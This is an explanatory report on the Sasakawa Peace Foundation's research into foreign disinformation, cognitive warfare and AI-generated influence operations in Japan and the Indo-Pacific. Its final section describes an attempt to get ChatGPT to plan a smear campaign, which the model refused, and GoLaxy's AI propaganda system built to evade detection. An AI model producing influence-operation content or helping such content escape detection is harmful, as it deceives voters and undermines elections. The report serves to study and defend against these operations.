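# The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's research on disinformation, cognitive warfare and AI-generated influence operations

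## The foundation's programme and how it defines the threat

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation (SPF) is a private, non-profit foundation in Tokyo that works on international affairs. Since 2019, a small team there has studied disinformation, meaning information spread to harm a society, as a Japanese national security problem. The team looks mainly at influence operations, which are organised and often concealed efforts, many of them by states, to change what people in another country think or do. It also uses the term cognitive warfare for conflict that targets how people perceive, judge and decide. The team has collected cases from Japan, Taiwan and the wider Indo-Pacific, and it follows the spread of AI-generated content. In February 2022, it made five recommendations to the Japanese government.

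The Nippon Foundation and the Japanese motorboat racing industry endowed the Sasakawa Peace Foundation (SPF) in September 1986, and SPF absorbed a foundation for ocean policy in 2015, according to its *History*. Its *Overview* lists an endowment of 96 billion yen in March 2026, another 121 billion yen in special assets, and operating expenses of 9.9 billion yen for fiscal 2026 (Japanese fiscal years start in April). The project that covers disinformation has a budget of 16 million yen that year, or about 0.16 per cent of those expenses.

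### From cyber defence to disinformation

SPF came to the subject by way of computer security. It convened a study group on cybersecurity in 2016, and in October 2018 it published the group's conclusions in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *日本にサイバーセキュリティ庁の創設を!* (2018), whose title means "Create a cybersecurity agency for Japan!". The proposal had three parts:

- The government should turn its existing cybersecurity centre in the Cabinet Secretariat into a full agency that handles attacks centrally and works with its foreign counterparts.
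- Parliament should rewrite the basic law on cybersecurity and set up a committee to watch for government intrusions on privacy.
- The state should build up an industry and a workforce, with a special zone for cybersecurity firms and teaching from primary school onwards.

Disinformation appears in none of these headline points, but the summary that opens the full text, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *日本にサイバーセキュリティ庁の創設を！* (2018), allows for it. The summary extends cybersecurity from the internet itself to the infrastructure and people connected to it, and then to the "Security of Democratic Society", since online information sways democratic decisions. In 2022 SPF repeated this list and added "Cognitive Security", the protection of the individual mind. With that addition, a false story about a politician counts as a kind of cyberattack. SPF uses the phrase "information-manipulation cyberattack"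 even when nobody hacked anything, which makes the tools of cyber defence look like the natural response to a rumour.

The "Cyber Fake News" study group, which had eight members and seven observers, worked this out. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation started the group in 2019 and ran it for three years. The group's discussions led to the foundation's *外国からのディスインフォメーションに備えを!* (2022), or "Prepare for disinformation from abroad!", the programme's central document.

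Those discussions also persuaded SPF that the Indo-Pacific needed separate research, so it formed a second study group for the region. This group now supplies the map of cases on SPF's *Disinformation Portal*. The portal does not give the group's founding date, but SPF already called the topic an ongoing debate in its plan for fiscal 2022, which is consistent with a start in 2021.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *日本のサイバー安全保障の確保Ⅲ* describes a forerunner project on cyber defence, followed by three phases of three years each. The foundation keeps yearly pages on budgets and staff, including *サイバー空間の防衛力強化Ⅲ* for fiscal 2018, *我が国のサイバー安全保障の確保* for 2021, and *Enhancing National Cyber Security Ⅱ* for 2022, with a later edition for 2024.

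| Fiscal years | Project | Budget, yen | Researchers in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–18 | Forerunner on cyber defence | 6.0 million (2018) | |
| 2019–21 | Phase I | 21.2 million (2021) | Tomoko Nagasako (2021) |
| 2022–24 | Phase II | 20.0 million (2022), 18.9 million (2024) | Jun Osawa and Nagasako (2022, 2023), Yasuhiro Kawakami and Diletta Fabiani (2024) |
| 2025–27 | Phase III | 15.2 million (2025), 16.0 million (2026) | Osawa and Fabiani |

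The Sasakawa Peace Foundation (SPF) programme has always funded other work alongside disinformation research. Phase II also covered the law of new military domains and active cyber defence (ACD), which goes beyond protecting one's own systems to act against an attacker, for example by tracing or disabling the attacker's servers. Phase III combines a study group on ACD with the collection and mapping of disinformation cases. SPF's own explanation for the third phase, given in *Enhancing National Cyber Security Ⅲ*, is that its earlier recommendations entered the national security strategy but implementation has been slow.

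The project has also changed departments. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *日本のサイバー安全保障の確保Ⅱ* lists it under the Security Studies Program in fiscal 2024. By fiscal 2026 it was in the foundation's *Strategy and Deterrence Program*, part of a larger Japan-U.S. and Security Studies Unit. Neighbouring projects include work on US–China relations and a tabletop exercise about nuclear escalation in the Taiwan Strait. The foundation's disinformation researchers therefore work alongside deterrence specialists, and their reports read like deterrence research.

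### The people, and a second institute

Jun Osawa has been involved the longest. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *サイバー空間の防衛力強化プロジェクト 政策提言発表 “日本にサイバーセキュリティ庁の創設を!* (2018) shows that he moderated the panel that launched the 2018 proposal, whose speakers included a former top official of the defence ministry. According to the foundation's *Jun Osawa*, he has worked in the government bodies that SPF tries to persuade: the Foreign Ministry, then the National Security Secretariat, and since 2023 the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), where he directs an office for cyber domain awareness. Nagasako, who ran the project when the 2022 report came out, has since moved to the IPA as well. Fabiani is a research fellow in the Strategy and Deterrence Program. Ryohei Suzuki writes the project's newsletters on information and cognitive warfare, which appear on the foundation's *サイバー安全保障研究* site.

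Osawa is also a senior research fellow at the Nakasone Peace Institute, a separate think tank with a similar project that is easy to confuse with the foundation's. The institute's *Research Project for Risks in the Information Sphere* began in fiscal 2023 and was planned to run for three years. Osawa chairs it, and its members include Nagasako and Suzuki, a doctoral student at Hitotsubashi University.

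The two projects differ in funding and output. A Foreign Ministry grant funds the Nakasone Peace Institute's work, while SPF lists its project as self-operated. The institute gathers social media posts and news in bulk. Its fiscal 2024 report to the ministry, *情報戦の状況把握と効果的な対応策/国際連携に関する調査研究* (2025), counts 21 briefings and study sessions for politicians and officials, plus an unpublished report for the ministry. SPF has produced the two policy proposals, the case map, the newsletters, and a run of articles and seminars. Because so many of the same people are involved in both projects, a judgement that appears in both is weak evidence of independent agreement.

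### What counts as disinformation

Most members of the "Cyber Fake News" study group disliked its name from the start. They thought "fake news" was too vague to use even in discussion, but SPF kept the term only because the public knew it.

For the 2022 report, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation (SPF) adopted three terms. Misinformation is wrong information that people pass on through error or carelessness, without meaning harm. Disinformation is information that people spread to attack society or the public interest. Malinformation is true information that people spread to cause harm, for instance through a leak or a harassment campaign. SPF credits these terms to an EU expert group, but its source line cites a 2017 report that Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan wrote for the Council of Europe, which is not an EU body.

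Under this definition, disinformation does not have to be false, as one of SPF's German cases shows. A young Syrian refugee took a selfie with Chancellor Angela Merkel at a refugee centre in Berlin and posted it on Facebook. In March 2016 the picture recirculated with a new caption identifying him as one of the Brussels bombers, and it was used to attack Merkel's migration policy. The photograph was genuine and the harm came from the false context, so a check for image tampering alone would have passed it.

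The border with malinformation is less clear. In 2016 hackers stole more than 19,000 emails from US Democratic National Committee officials, and websites published them. The emails revealed that party officials had worked against one of their own candidates, and the party chair resigned. On the chart, a leak of real emails is malinformation. SPF accepts that the two categories overlap and that attackers combine them, so in practice its category covers almost anything a hostile state deliberately spreads to damage another country's decisions.

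SPF then limits its scope to information that comes from abroad for the purpose of manipulation and threatens national security, by interfering in an election or destabilising society. It excludes domestic falsehoods because Article 21 of the Japanese constitution protects freedom of expression, which makes any blanket rule against them hard to defend, and because many of them pose no security problem. SPF argues that foreign governments cannot claim the constitutional protection, and that international law in principle forbids them to interfere in elections.

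The distinction between foreign and domestic sources makes sense in law but is hard to apply, because it depends on attribution, or establishing who is behind an operation. SPF's own list of 21 suspected cases since 2016 includes the 2018 election for governor of Okinawa, but notes that nobody knows whether the source was foreign or domestic, so the case may not meet SPF's definition. Domestic and foreign messages also mix. In SPF's account of the 2020 US election, the foreign campaign used QAnon, an American conspiracy movement whose believers would have posted without foreign prompting.

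SPF acknowledged that it was uncertain how far any of this applied to Japan in 2022, because there was still no clearly confirmed case of serious foreign manipulation there. It attributed the absence of such cases partly to the difficulty of the Japanese language for outsiders, and warned that AI translation had become natural enough to overcome that barrier. Much of the argument for acting in Japan therefore relied on cases abroad and on a forecast.

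### An attack on cognition, step by step

SPF uses a flow diagram to explain how disinformation affects a person. Information arrives through the five senses and stays briefly in a sensory buffer. A perceptual filter, made up of the person's language, culture, history, surroundings, values and beliefs, selects what gets through. The selected material reaches working memory, where the person compares it with long-term memory (knowledge, past events, images) and judges it. Repetition fixes some of it in long-term memory. The comparison produces a response, which may be an emotion or an action.

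The obvious way for an attacker to intervene is to feed false material to a person's eyes and ears. A subtler way is to wrap that material in a narrative that calls up things the person already remembers, so that those memories help change their whole picture of the situation.

SPF does not run an example through the diagram, but another of its German cases, the "Lisa case" of January 2016, fits it well. Russian state media reported again and again that Arab refugees had raped a 13-year-old Russian-German girl. The story was baseless. Take a viewer in Germany who follows the news in Russian and already worries about migration:

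1. The report reaches her eyes and ears through Channel One, RT or Sputnik, and then through social media accounts that pass it on.
2. It gets through her filter easily, because it comes in her own language and agrees with what she believes.
3. In working memory she compares it with what she remembers of earlier news about refugees and crime, and finds it plausible.
4. Each repetition strengthens the memory, until the story itself becomes part of the background against which she judges the next one.
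5. She feels anger, and perhaps she joins a demonstration.

The first and last steps, the broadcasts and the demonstrations against refugees in many places, are on record. The three steps between them are inferred. Nobody in SPF's account measured what the demonstrators had watched or asked whether they would have demonstrated without the broadcasts.

Microtargeting, the advertising technique of choosing an audience from data on its habits and opinions, belongs at the filter stage of the diagram because it lets an attacker pick people whose beliefs will let the message in. As evidence, SPF cites the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts and bought 3,393 political advertisements on Facebook around the 2016 US election. An estimated 11.4 million Americans saw the advertisements, but that figure measures only how many people they reached, which is the first stage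 of the diagram. SPF is somewhat inconsistent about the effect of the 2016 operations. Early in the report it repeats the view that they greatly affected the result, but a few pages later it concedes that the email leak's effect on the vote remains unquantified.

SPF's staff compiled the diagram from "various materials" that they do not name. It resembles the standard textbook picture of memory, with an arrow added for the attacker. It is useful as a checklist of places where a message can act, but it gives no way to estimate how many people a given message will influence.

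### Russian and Chinese doctrine

SPF names Russia as one of the two states most active in this kind of conflict and describes its approach as a struggle to control the psychology of an opposing society. On the battlefield this means *maskirovka*, deception that hides or distorts what a particular opponent perceives. At the strategic level, Russia looks for contradictions that already exist in the other society and amplifies them with false stories and other means until the society damages itself. SPF believes Russia's larger aim is to weaken the West and shift the strategic balance in its own favour, and it counts the alliance between Japan and the United States among the targets.

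"Reflexive control" is the most distinctive idea in this account. One side influences the opponent's memory and judgement to steer the cycle of stimulus and response, and so shapes the opponent's decisions. The opponent then makes a decision that suits the attacker, but believes it was made freely. This does not require the opponent to agree with the attacker, so a German could march against refugees in January 2016 without having any opinion about Russia.

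SPF's account of China starts with Sun Tzu's ideal of subduing an enemy without fighting, then turns to the "three warfares" that the People's Liberation Army wrote into its political work regulations in 2003: public opinion warfare, psychological warfare and legal warfare (the use of law as a weapon). In 2015 the army's stated goal became winning "informatised" wars, and in 2017 it became winning "intelligentised" wars, which SPF explains as victory in artificial intelligence and in the cognitive domain.

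The notion of "control of the brain" (*seinōken* in Japanese), a phrase modelled on "command of the air", came with that shift. SPF lists three methods. Cognitive suppression weakens or removes the enemy's ability to perceive what is happening. Cognitive shaping uses false information to break the enemy's will and cause wrong judgements. Cognitive domination interferes with how the enemy makes decisions. These methods correspond roughly to successive stages of SPF's diagram, in which a person receives information, interprets it and makes a decision.

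SPF footnotes its election cases heavily, but its pages on Russian and Chinese doctrine have no footnotes and name no Russian or Chinese military author, so a reader cannot check whether an idea is official policy or one officer's essay. SPF is careful to say only that the three methods of brain control are under consideration in China, which does not show that the army can carry them out.

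## Case studies of Japan, Taiwan and the Indo-Pacific

In 2022, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation published a list of 21 suspected cases of interference, which its staff compiled from press reports and government announcements. Russia appears as the suspected state in 14 cases and China in eight. The list has a column for the suspected state but none for the level of confidence, so readers have to go back to the individual case to judge an attribution. The only signs of doubt are the brackets around China for the 2020 US election and an "unknown" for Okinawa.

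Hong Kong in 2019 is the best-attributed of the East Asian cases. Twitter identified more than 900 accounts working against the city's protest movement, and Facebook removed a small set of accounts, pages and groups, whose posts included one likening protesters to Islamic State. Both companies concluded that the Chinese state was behind the activity. Their judgement carries some weight because they can see registration and login data that outsiders cannot. SPF cites no comparable attribution for Japan or Taiwan.

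### Two warnings from Okinawa

SPF attributed the lack of a clearly confirmed case of foreign disinformation in Japan to the language barrier and the country's home-grown social media platforms. It did describe two episodes it found worrying in Okinawa, the southern prefecture that hosts a large share of the US forces in Japan.

During Okinawa's 2018 election for governor, two websites appeared under the names "Okinawa governor's election 2018" and "Okinawa base problem.com". They carried stories about Denny Tamaki, a candidate who opposed the construction of a US base, and about the late governor Takeshi Onaga, who had also opposed it. Social media users spread the stories. Two local newspapers, the Ryukyu Shimpo and the Okinawa Times, checked them and found them false. The Ryukyu Shimpo also tried to trace the author and found one person's name on both sites, but it never established who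 was behind them.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation (SPF) accepts that domestic opponents of Tamaki are the likelier source of the websites. It keeps the foreign possibility open because the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper has questioned Japan's title to Okinawa, and because Russia has called the US bases there an obstacle to relations with Japan. These are reasons for China and Russia to take an interest in Okinawa, but they explain the websites poorly, since the sites attacked Tamaki, the candidate whose view of the bases suited both countries better. SPF argues that an attacker may want to discredit elections themselves, whoever wins, which is possible but could be said of any smear in any election.

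By contrast, a later study in Hitotsubashi University's list of publications examines a widely shared set of posts from the same election that portrayed Tamaki as an agent of China. The posts relied on fear of Chinese interference and appealed to conservatives and non-partisans across Japan as well as to Okinawan voters. *Fear of Influence Operations*, a later briefing on the same list, looks at how people in Okinawa perceive Chinese operations and reports that researchers and the public tend to exaggerate the local impact. It urges researchers to ask, among other things, where a narrative began. A complaint about the bases may be Okinawan in origin even if a Chinese account repeats it.

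SPF's other warning case is the Ryukyu Shimpo's lead front-page story of 3 October 2019, which reported that the United States planned to deploy new intermediate-range ballistic missiles in Okinawa, perhaps within two years, and had already told Russia. The information came from a Russian government official. Tamaki, by then governor, raised the report with Pentagon officials on 18 October during a visit to the United States, and they denied any such plan.

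The story's foreign source is known, but the intent behind it is unclear. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation (SPF) mentions a view that Russia planted the story because it was worried about the end of the treaty banning such missiles, but does not say whose view this is. Its only footnote on the episode cites the newspaper article. The official may have wanted to stir up trouble over the bases, or may have sincerely misread American plans. SPF defines disinformation as requiring intent to harm, so only the first would count. The story also needed no bots or fake accounts, so a unit monitoring social media would not have detected it before the newspaper went on sale.

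### Three elections in Taiwan

Three of the 21 entries concern Taiwan, and all three are attributed to China. Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) keeps its distance from Beijing, while the Kuomintang (KMT) favours closer ties.

Before the presidential election of January 2016, hackers sent targeted phishing emails to Taiwanese officials and independence activists. Analysts suspected APT12, a group with probable links to the Chinese army. No leaks or disinformation based on stolen material followed, and the Sasakawa Peace Foundation (SPF) documents no attempt to change votes through false information before the election. After Tsai Ing-wen of the DPP won with 56 per cent of the vote, internet users left some 50,000 hostile comments on her Facebook page. SPF took this figure from a 2017 study by Jigsaw, a Google unit, and does not say who wrote the comments.

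The DPP lost heavily in the local elections of November 2018. Its spokesperson blamed false information from China and called the interference an internationally recognised fact, but SPF found no details of any specific attack. In Kaohsiung, where the KMT's Han Kuo-yu became mayor, his YouTube videos had collected about a million "likes". The DPP said patriotic internet users in China had swung Taiwanese opinion by force of numbers. SPF took both the spokesperson's statement and this explanation from a column in the magazine Nikkei Business, published four days after the vote, so the account is second-hand and comes from the party that lost. The case also stretches the definition of disinformation, because a "like" contains no false information and deceives only if viewers mistake foreign approval for local support.

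The Sasakawa Peace Foundation refers to analyses of Taiwan's January 2020 presidential election that Taiwanese authorities and an American think tank made after the vote. However, its footnotes cite a September 2019 hearing of a US congressional commission and a December 2019 online article, which both predate the election and so cannot cover the end of the campaign. These sources describe Chinese pressure on Taiwanese living in China to go home and vote, and favourable coverage in Taiwanese media. The think tank judged that Beijing's preferred candidates had gained support, but Han lost to Tsai by about 5.5 million votes to 8.2 million. Interference was also a campaign issue, with Tsai warning of Chinese infiltration and Han accusing her of exploiting anti-Chinese feeling.

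SPF writes that the "50 cent army", commenters whom the Chinese Communist Party pays to post online, made at least 2,500 attacks a day on Taiwanese websites. It gives no source for the figure and does not define an attack, which could mean anything from a rude comment to an attempted hack.

### The Indo-Pacific report of 2023

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation (SPF)'s second study group began work in fiscal 2021, and SPF published its report, dated November 2023. Harumichi Yuasa of Meiji University chaired the group of five academics, and six guest speakers spoke about their own countries or regions. Tomoko Nagasako, then at SPF, wrote the chapter on Australia and summarised the guests' talks. Another member, Satoshi Narihara, wrote about the US government and the platforms.

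| Place | Author or speaker | Main sources of disinformation described |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Tomoko Nagasako | Partly unknown; suspicion of China in 2019 |
| India | Rakesh Batabyal, Bharat Kumar Nayak | Political parties and Hindu nationalist groups |
| Indonesia | Ika Idris | Partisan media, religious groups, influencers who support the government |
| Philippines | Yvonne Chua | Domestic political camps; more Chinese state media since 2023 |
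| Singapore | Kei Koga | Domestic posts, many about Covid-19 |
| South Korea | Eijiro Mizutani | Election candidates and, in 2012, the intelligence service |
| Taiwan | Puma Shen | Chinese state and party bodies, with Taiwanese helpers |
| Thailand | Lasse Schuldt | Fraudsters and sellers; also the Thai army |

SPF's 2022 proposals covered only foreign disinformation, but the speakers described a largely domestic problem in most of these countries. The best-proven operation in the volume took place in South Korea, where the intelligence service allegedly used about 3,500 accounts to post some 275,000 messages against opponents of Park Geun-hye, who won the presidency in 2012. In 2018 the supreme court upheld a four-year prison sentence for the agency's former head. Idris argued that Indonesians have to guard against their own government's social media teams rather than a foreign state's.

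Yuasa also concluded that in much of the region, measures against disinformation protect governments more than they protect democracy. He acknowledged that some cases are hard to judge, such as Indonesia's partial block on Instagram and WhatsApp during the riots that followed its 2019 election. He recommended that Japan concentrate on foreign interference and leave its citizens' speech alone as far as possible.

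SPF's 2022 list names China as the interfering state in the Australian election of May 2019. Nagasako set out the evidence in a later SPF report. Hackers had entered the networks of parliament and the main parties that February, and Australia's signals intelligence agency reportedly concluded that China's Ministry of State Security was responsible. The most prominent false story of the campaign was that the Labor Party planned a 40 per cent "death tax". Facebook found no sign of foreign involvement in the story, and Nagasako thought it unlikely to have come from China. The government's election taskforce found no foreign interference. Nagasako nevertheless judged it highly likely that China had aimed to run a disinformation campaign. The evidence for Chinese hacking is good, but it does not show that a campaign of false stories followed, so the list entry rests on suspicion.

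Puma Shen of National Taipei University offered better evidence on Taiwan than the 2022 report had. He described accounts that first praised the Taiwanese government to attract DPP supporters and then spread disinformation. Hundreds of connected accounts, set up through Cambodian internet addresses, posted Chinese material within the same minute. From May to July 2021, eight YouTube channels drew about 30 million views with computer-voiced articles, many of them conspiracy theories about Covid-19. Such coordination is hard to explain as coincidence, but it does not show which of the many Chinese army, party and state bodies gave the orders.

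Shen's main concern was money. He joined a Facebook group that paid members to share anti-American and anti-Japanese articles, and found that a member could earn about $1,500 a month. Of the ten Taiwanese YouTubers who earned the most from online donations in 2019, seven spread pro-China messages, but Shen had no proof that China paid them, and their audience may simply have rewarded that content. He therefore trusted disclosure of funding more than punishment or fact-checking.

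### What fact-checkers achieved

Masato Kajimoto of the University of Hong Kong counted more than 110 fact-checking organisations in Asia at the end of 2021. Duke University counted 89 that year, even with the Middle East included, because it excluded government-run services. These services are characteristic of the region, and Kajimoto considered them open to abuse. Hong Kong's police, for example, used the hashtag "#factcheck" mostly to rebut criticism of themselves.

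He compared joint projects by independent fact-checkers in three countries, as the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's report sets out:

- In the Philippines, 11 news organisations and three universities published 131 checks during the 2019 midterm campaign. The two opposition candidates whom false stories targeted most had looked likely to win seats, and both lost. A larger alliance formed for the 2022 presidential election, in which Leni Robredo was the main target, and Ferdinand Marcos Jr. beat her by a landslide.
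- In Okinawa in 2018, the main target, Tamaki, won. Some researchers thought that the checks leaned to one side and that partisans had exploited them. The project also concentrated on social media, although newspapers and television have great influence in Japanese politics.
- In Indonesia, 25 organisations produced more than 1,000 checks over about a year before the 2019 presidential election. Observers thought that false stories had not greatly affected the result, but the government was also policing online conversation at the time.

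Kajimoto did not claim that fact-checking decided any of these elections or that it failed. Nobody knows how people would have voted without the false stories, or with the stories but no fact-checks. He was more confident of its long-term value, because fact-checkers leave an accurate record and often expose people who produce false material for political gain or advertising money. That value depends on trust, which is easily lost when governments and parties call their own rebuttals fact-checks.

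### The map and the newsletters

SPF now collects cases in a database and displays them on an online map of the Indo-Pacific. According to its portal, the data run to February 2026 and updates continue. The portal covers misinformation and rumours as well as disinformation, so an entry on the map need not involve a foreign state or any intent to harm. The map's introduction does not explain what each entry records or how staff choose cases, and it gives no totals for Japan, Taiwan or any other country.

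A typical item in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's newsletters names the organisation that found the case, describes the claim and the platforms, identifies any suspected actor, and links to the original report. In May 2025 the foundation logged false stories about the clash between India and Pakistan over Kashmir, and operations using bots and deepfakes ahead of elections in the Philippines and South Korea. The issue for February and March 2026 includes 20 Facebook pages, run mainly from Vietnam, that attacked immigration policy. Separate pages addressed Australians and Britons in their own accents. Because the same formula was so easily adapted to different countries, a business could be behind the pages as well as a government.

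The same issue reports a network of more than 330 fake accounts on X, Tumblr, Blogspot, Quora and YouTube. On 26 February 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank in Washington, described it as a Chinese influence operation and divided it into six clusters. The largest, with 151 accounts, blamed Donald Trump for worsening the fentanyl crisis. Another portrayed Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who had just won Japan's lower house election by a landslide, as corrupt and militaristic. The summary by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation (SPF) does not give the size of that cluster, but the five smaller clusters had only about 180 accounts in total. It also omits audience figures and the evidence for Chinese control. SPF relayed the finding without investigating the network, and the newsletter warns that its cases may not yet be on the map.

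Collections like these are most useful for learning how operators work. They show accounts that build an audience with harmless or friendly posts before changing what they post, and stories that move to another platform when a company blocks them. They also show which disputes attract false stories, such as those over military bases, migration and religion, and which politicians become targets.

The case studies cannot show how common influence operations are. A case enters a newsletter because a newspaper, company or think tank published something about it, so the number of entries can rise simply because more people are looking. Tsai and Takaichi won despite the attacks on them, and Robredo lost, but these election results do not show how the attacks affected votes.

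Measuring an effect requires a comparison group, and the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's newsletter summarises a study that had one. In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues switched some users of X from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one. They found that these users' views on policy and current events became more conservative, and published the results in *Nature* in 2026. The foundation's two reports include no such test for any of their election cases.

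## Monitoring of AI-generated content

In 2022, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation warned that AI translation was removing Japan's language barrier, and it was concerned about both elections and a future constitutional referendum. By the lower house election of February 2026, ordinary chatbots could write fluent Japanese, so that election is a fair test of the forecast.

### The language barrier and the February 2026 election

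Kazumi Naganuma's *中国人民解放軍が想定する認知域作戦の特徴* (2025), a paper on Chinese cognitive operations from the defence ministry's research institute, still treats language as a weakness of both China and Russia. Russian state media had tried to reach Nordic and Baltic audiences in their own languages, but readers could easily recognise the faulty machine translation, and Russia had to fall back on the region's Russian speakers. Naganuma expects Chinese operations to become considerably harder to counter if the People's Liberation Army solves this problem with generative AI. SPF had treated the same change as under way almost four years earlier.

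An operator who knows no Japanese can still inflame a quarrel by reposting what Japanese users have already written. During the upper house election of July 2025, a cybersecurity company found about 9,400 accounts that behaved like bots, for example by reposting particular claims in bulk, according to Asia News Network's *Certain claims spread rapidly on social media during Japan's Upper House election* (2026), but the number of accounts does not show who ran them.

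The Sasakawa Peace Foundation published a warning by Ryohei Suzuki on 3 February 2026, shortly before Japan's lower house vote. Suzuki thought that people might use generative AI to smear candidates or manipulate voters' impressions, and that the short campaign could end before anyone had checked the claims. Suzuki had no examples from Japan and used ones from Bangladesh and Nepal, which were also about to vote.

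In SPF's next newsletter, at the end of March, Suzuki wrote that several news organisations had reported Chinese influence operations during the election, and that generative AI had reportedly increased the number of posts in Japanese. SPF had predicted this in 2022. The two-sentence passage gives no number of posts, no example and no named news outlet. On 30 March SPF also posted the video of a seminar that looked back at foreign influence operations and the election.

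OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) provides firmer evidence of what Chinese officials wanted. In mid-October 2025, a Chinese law enforcement official asked ChatGPT to draft a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, including by spreading negative comments about her and criticising her position on immigration, according to Jiji Press' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026). Khabarhub's *Digital shadows over Tokyo* (2026) reported that ChatGPT refused and OpenAI banned the account. Such a refusal protects Japan only as long as the official has no other model to use. The episode came almost four months before the election and does not show that any resulting post reached a voter.

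A second case is the network of more than 330 fake accounts that attacked Takaichi, among other targets. However, FDD's *Chinese Online Influence Operation Spreads Anti-American Conspiracy Claims* (2026) describes the network's connection to China only as "likely".

Much AI content in the February 2026 House of Representatives election may have had nothing to do with foreign states. GMO Brand Security and the AI company NABLAS surveyed social media during the campaign. GMO Brand Security's *2026年2月衆議院選挙におけるSNS調査報告* (2026) cautions that using AI does not in itself make a post disinformation, and that people often spread such material without malice. A count of AI-made posts is therefore a poor measure of the number of influence operations.

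The forecast has been partly correct. Language is no longer a barrier for a determined operator, and there are credible reports of Chinese interest in using AI against a Japanese politician. However, SPF has not shown that AI-written Japanese posts reached many voters.

### The newsletters

Most of SPF's regular monitoring appears in Suzuki's newsletters on information and cognitive warfare. Nine issues came out between April 2025 and March 2026, and no tenth had appeared on the foundation's site by late August 2026. Each issue opens with a short summary, then covers recent cases, new research and one theme, such as climate change, protest movements or Moldova's parliamentary election.

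Suzuki mostly summarises other people's investigations. A frequent source is Cyabra, which sells fake-account detection and so has a commercial interest in finding fake accounts. Cyabra judged that 37 per cent of accounts in an online argument about US tariffs were fake, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's summer 2025 issue. That autumn, the foundation reported Cyabra's figures of 34 per cent for a sample of accounts discussing Nepal's protests and 26 per cent for accounts supporting Scottish independence. None of these summaries explains how Cyabra identifies fake accounts or how often it mistakes real people for them. Without an error rate, readers cannot tell whether the difference between 26 and 37 per cent is real.

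The newsletters are a convenient guide to work in several languages, but they are much less useful for measuring the threat to Japan, which they seldom mention. One exception, in the January 2026 issue, is a false claim on X that Japan had barred Israeli tourists over the war in Gaza. It came from a set of eight accounts whose claims drew more than 16 million views in total. The claim used Japan only to make Israel look isolated.

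### More fakes, and subtler ones

In March 2025, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation and the Yomiuri Shimbun, a national newspaper, held a forum in Tokyo on fighting disinformation. Jun Osawa argued there that generative AI was making disinformation subtler, more plentiful and therefore more influential. He wanted investigators to identify attackers and expose their campaigns. The foundation carries a student newspaper's account of the event.

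The newsletters' strongest evidence is for the claim about quantity. After a large military operation against Iran began on 28 February 2026, Cyabra found a network of fake accounts on TikTok, Facebook, X and Instagram. The accounts posted AI-made videos of Iranian strikes on cities and landmarks in the region to make Iran look like the winner. The videos drew more than 145 million plays in less than two weeks. This count includes repeat viewings and plays by people who scrolled on after a second or recognised the fake.

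Between 14 December 2025 and 14 January 2026, before a general election, Bangladesh's Daily Star found 97 AI-made items on Facebook, posted by 11 pages, six accounts and two groups. In one video, a supposed newsreader said that the United States would spare no effort to return the Awami League to power, and Donald Trump appeared to call for a free and fair election. Another newspaper, Prothom Alo, found two AI videos with more than a million views each, one of which showed a man in army uniform endorsing a party.

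The Daily Star's count of 97 items in a month is small for a platform the size of Facebook, and it covers only what its reporters found. In Kosovo, fact-checkers examined 70 Facebook items in July and August 2025 and found that AI had produced 25 of them. They had picked items that looked suspicious, so the share among all posts was surely far lower.

The existence of AI fakes also lets politicians dismiss real videos as fake. Before Nepal's election in March 2026, a video spread that appeared to show Balendra Shah, a former mayor of Kathmandu, shoving a member of his own party. Shah said that AI had made it. Experts had not determined whether the video was real when Suzuki wrote about it, so voters had to judge for themselves.

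Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, give some idea of what operators of influence campaigns are trying to build. A national security institute at Vanderbilt University obtained the documents, and the New York Times reported on them in August 2025. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's summary, GoLaxy uses AI to collect information, monitor people and manipulate opinion. Its "smart propaganda system", GoPro, tailors content to look more authentic, adapt in real time and escape detection. The newspaper reported that GoLaxy had worked to suppress opposition to Hong Kong's national security law and to weaken the Democratic Progressive Party in Taiwan's presidential election. The company may also have gathered information on US legislators and on American warships near Taiwan.

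*China Uses AI-Generated Personas to Interfere in Taiwan Elections* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, adds reports that GoLaxy built fake personas to target influential people before Taiwan's elections in 2026 and 2028. AI wrote the entry's summary, so it is useful for finding those reports but is not evidence itself. The leaked documents are better evidence, but mainly of what GoLaxy can offer, since a company has every reason to make its product sound effective.

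Osawa described a similar method at a Nakasone Peace Institute webinar in January 2026. He said Russian operators now use local influencers and AI-made "persona accounts" that pose as local citizens, then amplify the posts with AI-driven bots. He added that China had begun to adopt Russian methods and ran fake local news sites in about 30 countries, including Japan.

Chatbots give an attacker another way to spread claims without fake accounts. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British research group, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, 18 per cent of the answers cited sources linked to Russian intelligence or state media under EU sanctions. Questions about Ukrainian conscription produced such citations most often. Some answers may have cited a Russian outlet in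 order to contradict it. Still, chatbots can weaken the language barrier by putting Russian claims into the user's own language without any effort from Russia. The institute did not test Japanese, so the 18 per cent figure may not apply to Japan.

A chatbot's country of origin does not reliably predict what it will write. Researchers compared DeepSeek, a Chinese model, with three Western models. They found that DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping more favourably in simplified Chinese than in English, and that it also described Japan, Taiwan and the United States more favourably than China.

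### Detecting a fake or proving a source

People who doubt a video may ask a chatbot about it. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested this in January 2026 with videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Without Sora's watermark, the three chatbots usually failed to recognise the videos as AI-made. ChatGPT did badly even though OpenAI makes both products. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's newsletter gives these figures:

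| Chatbot | Failed to recognise, no watermark | Recognised, with watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 100% |

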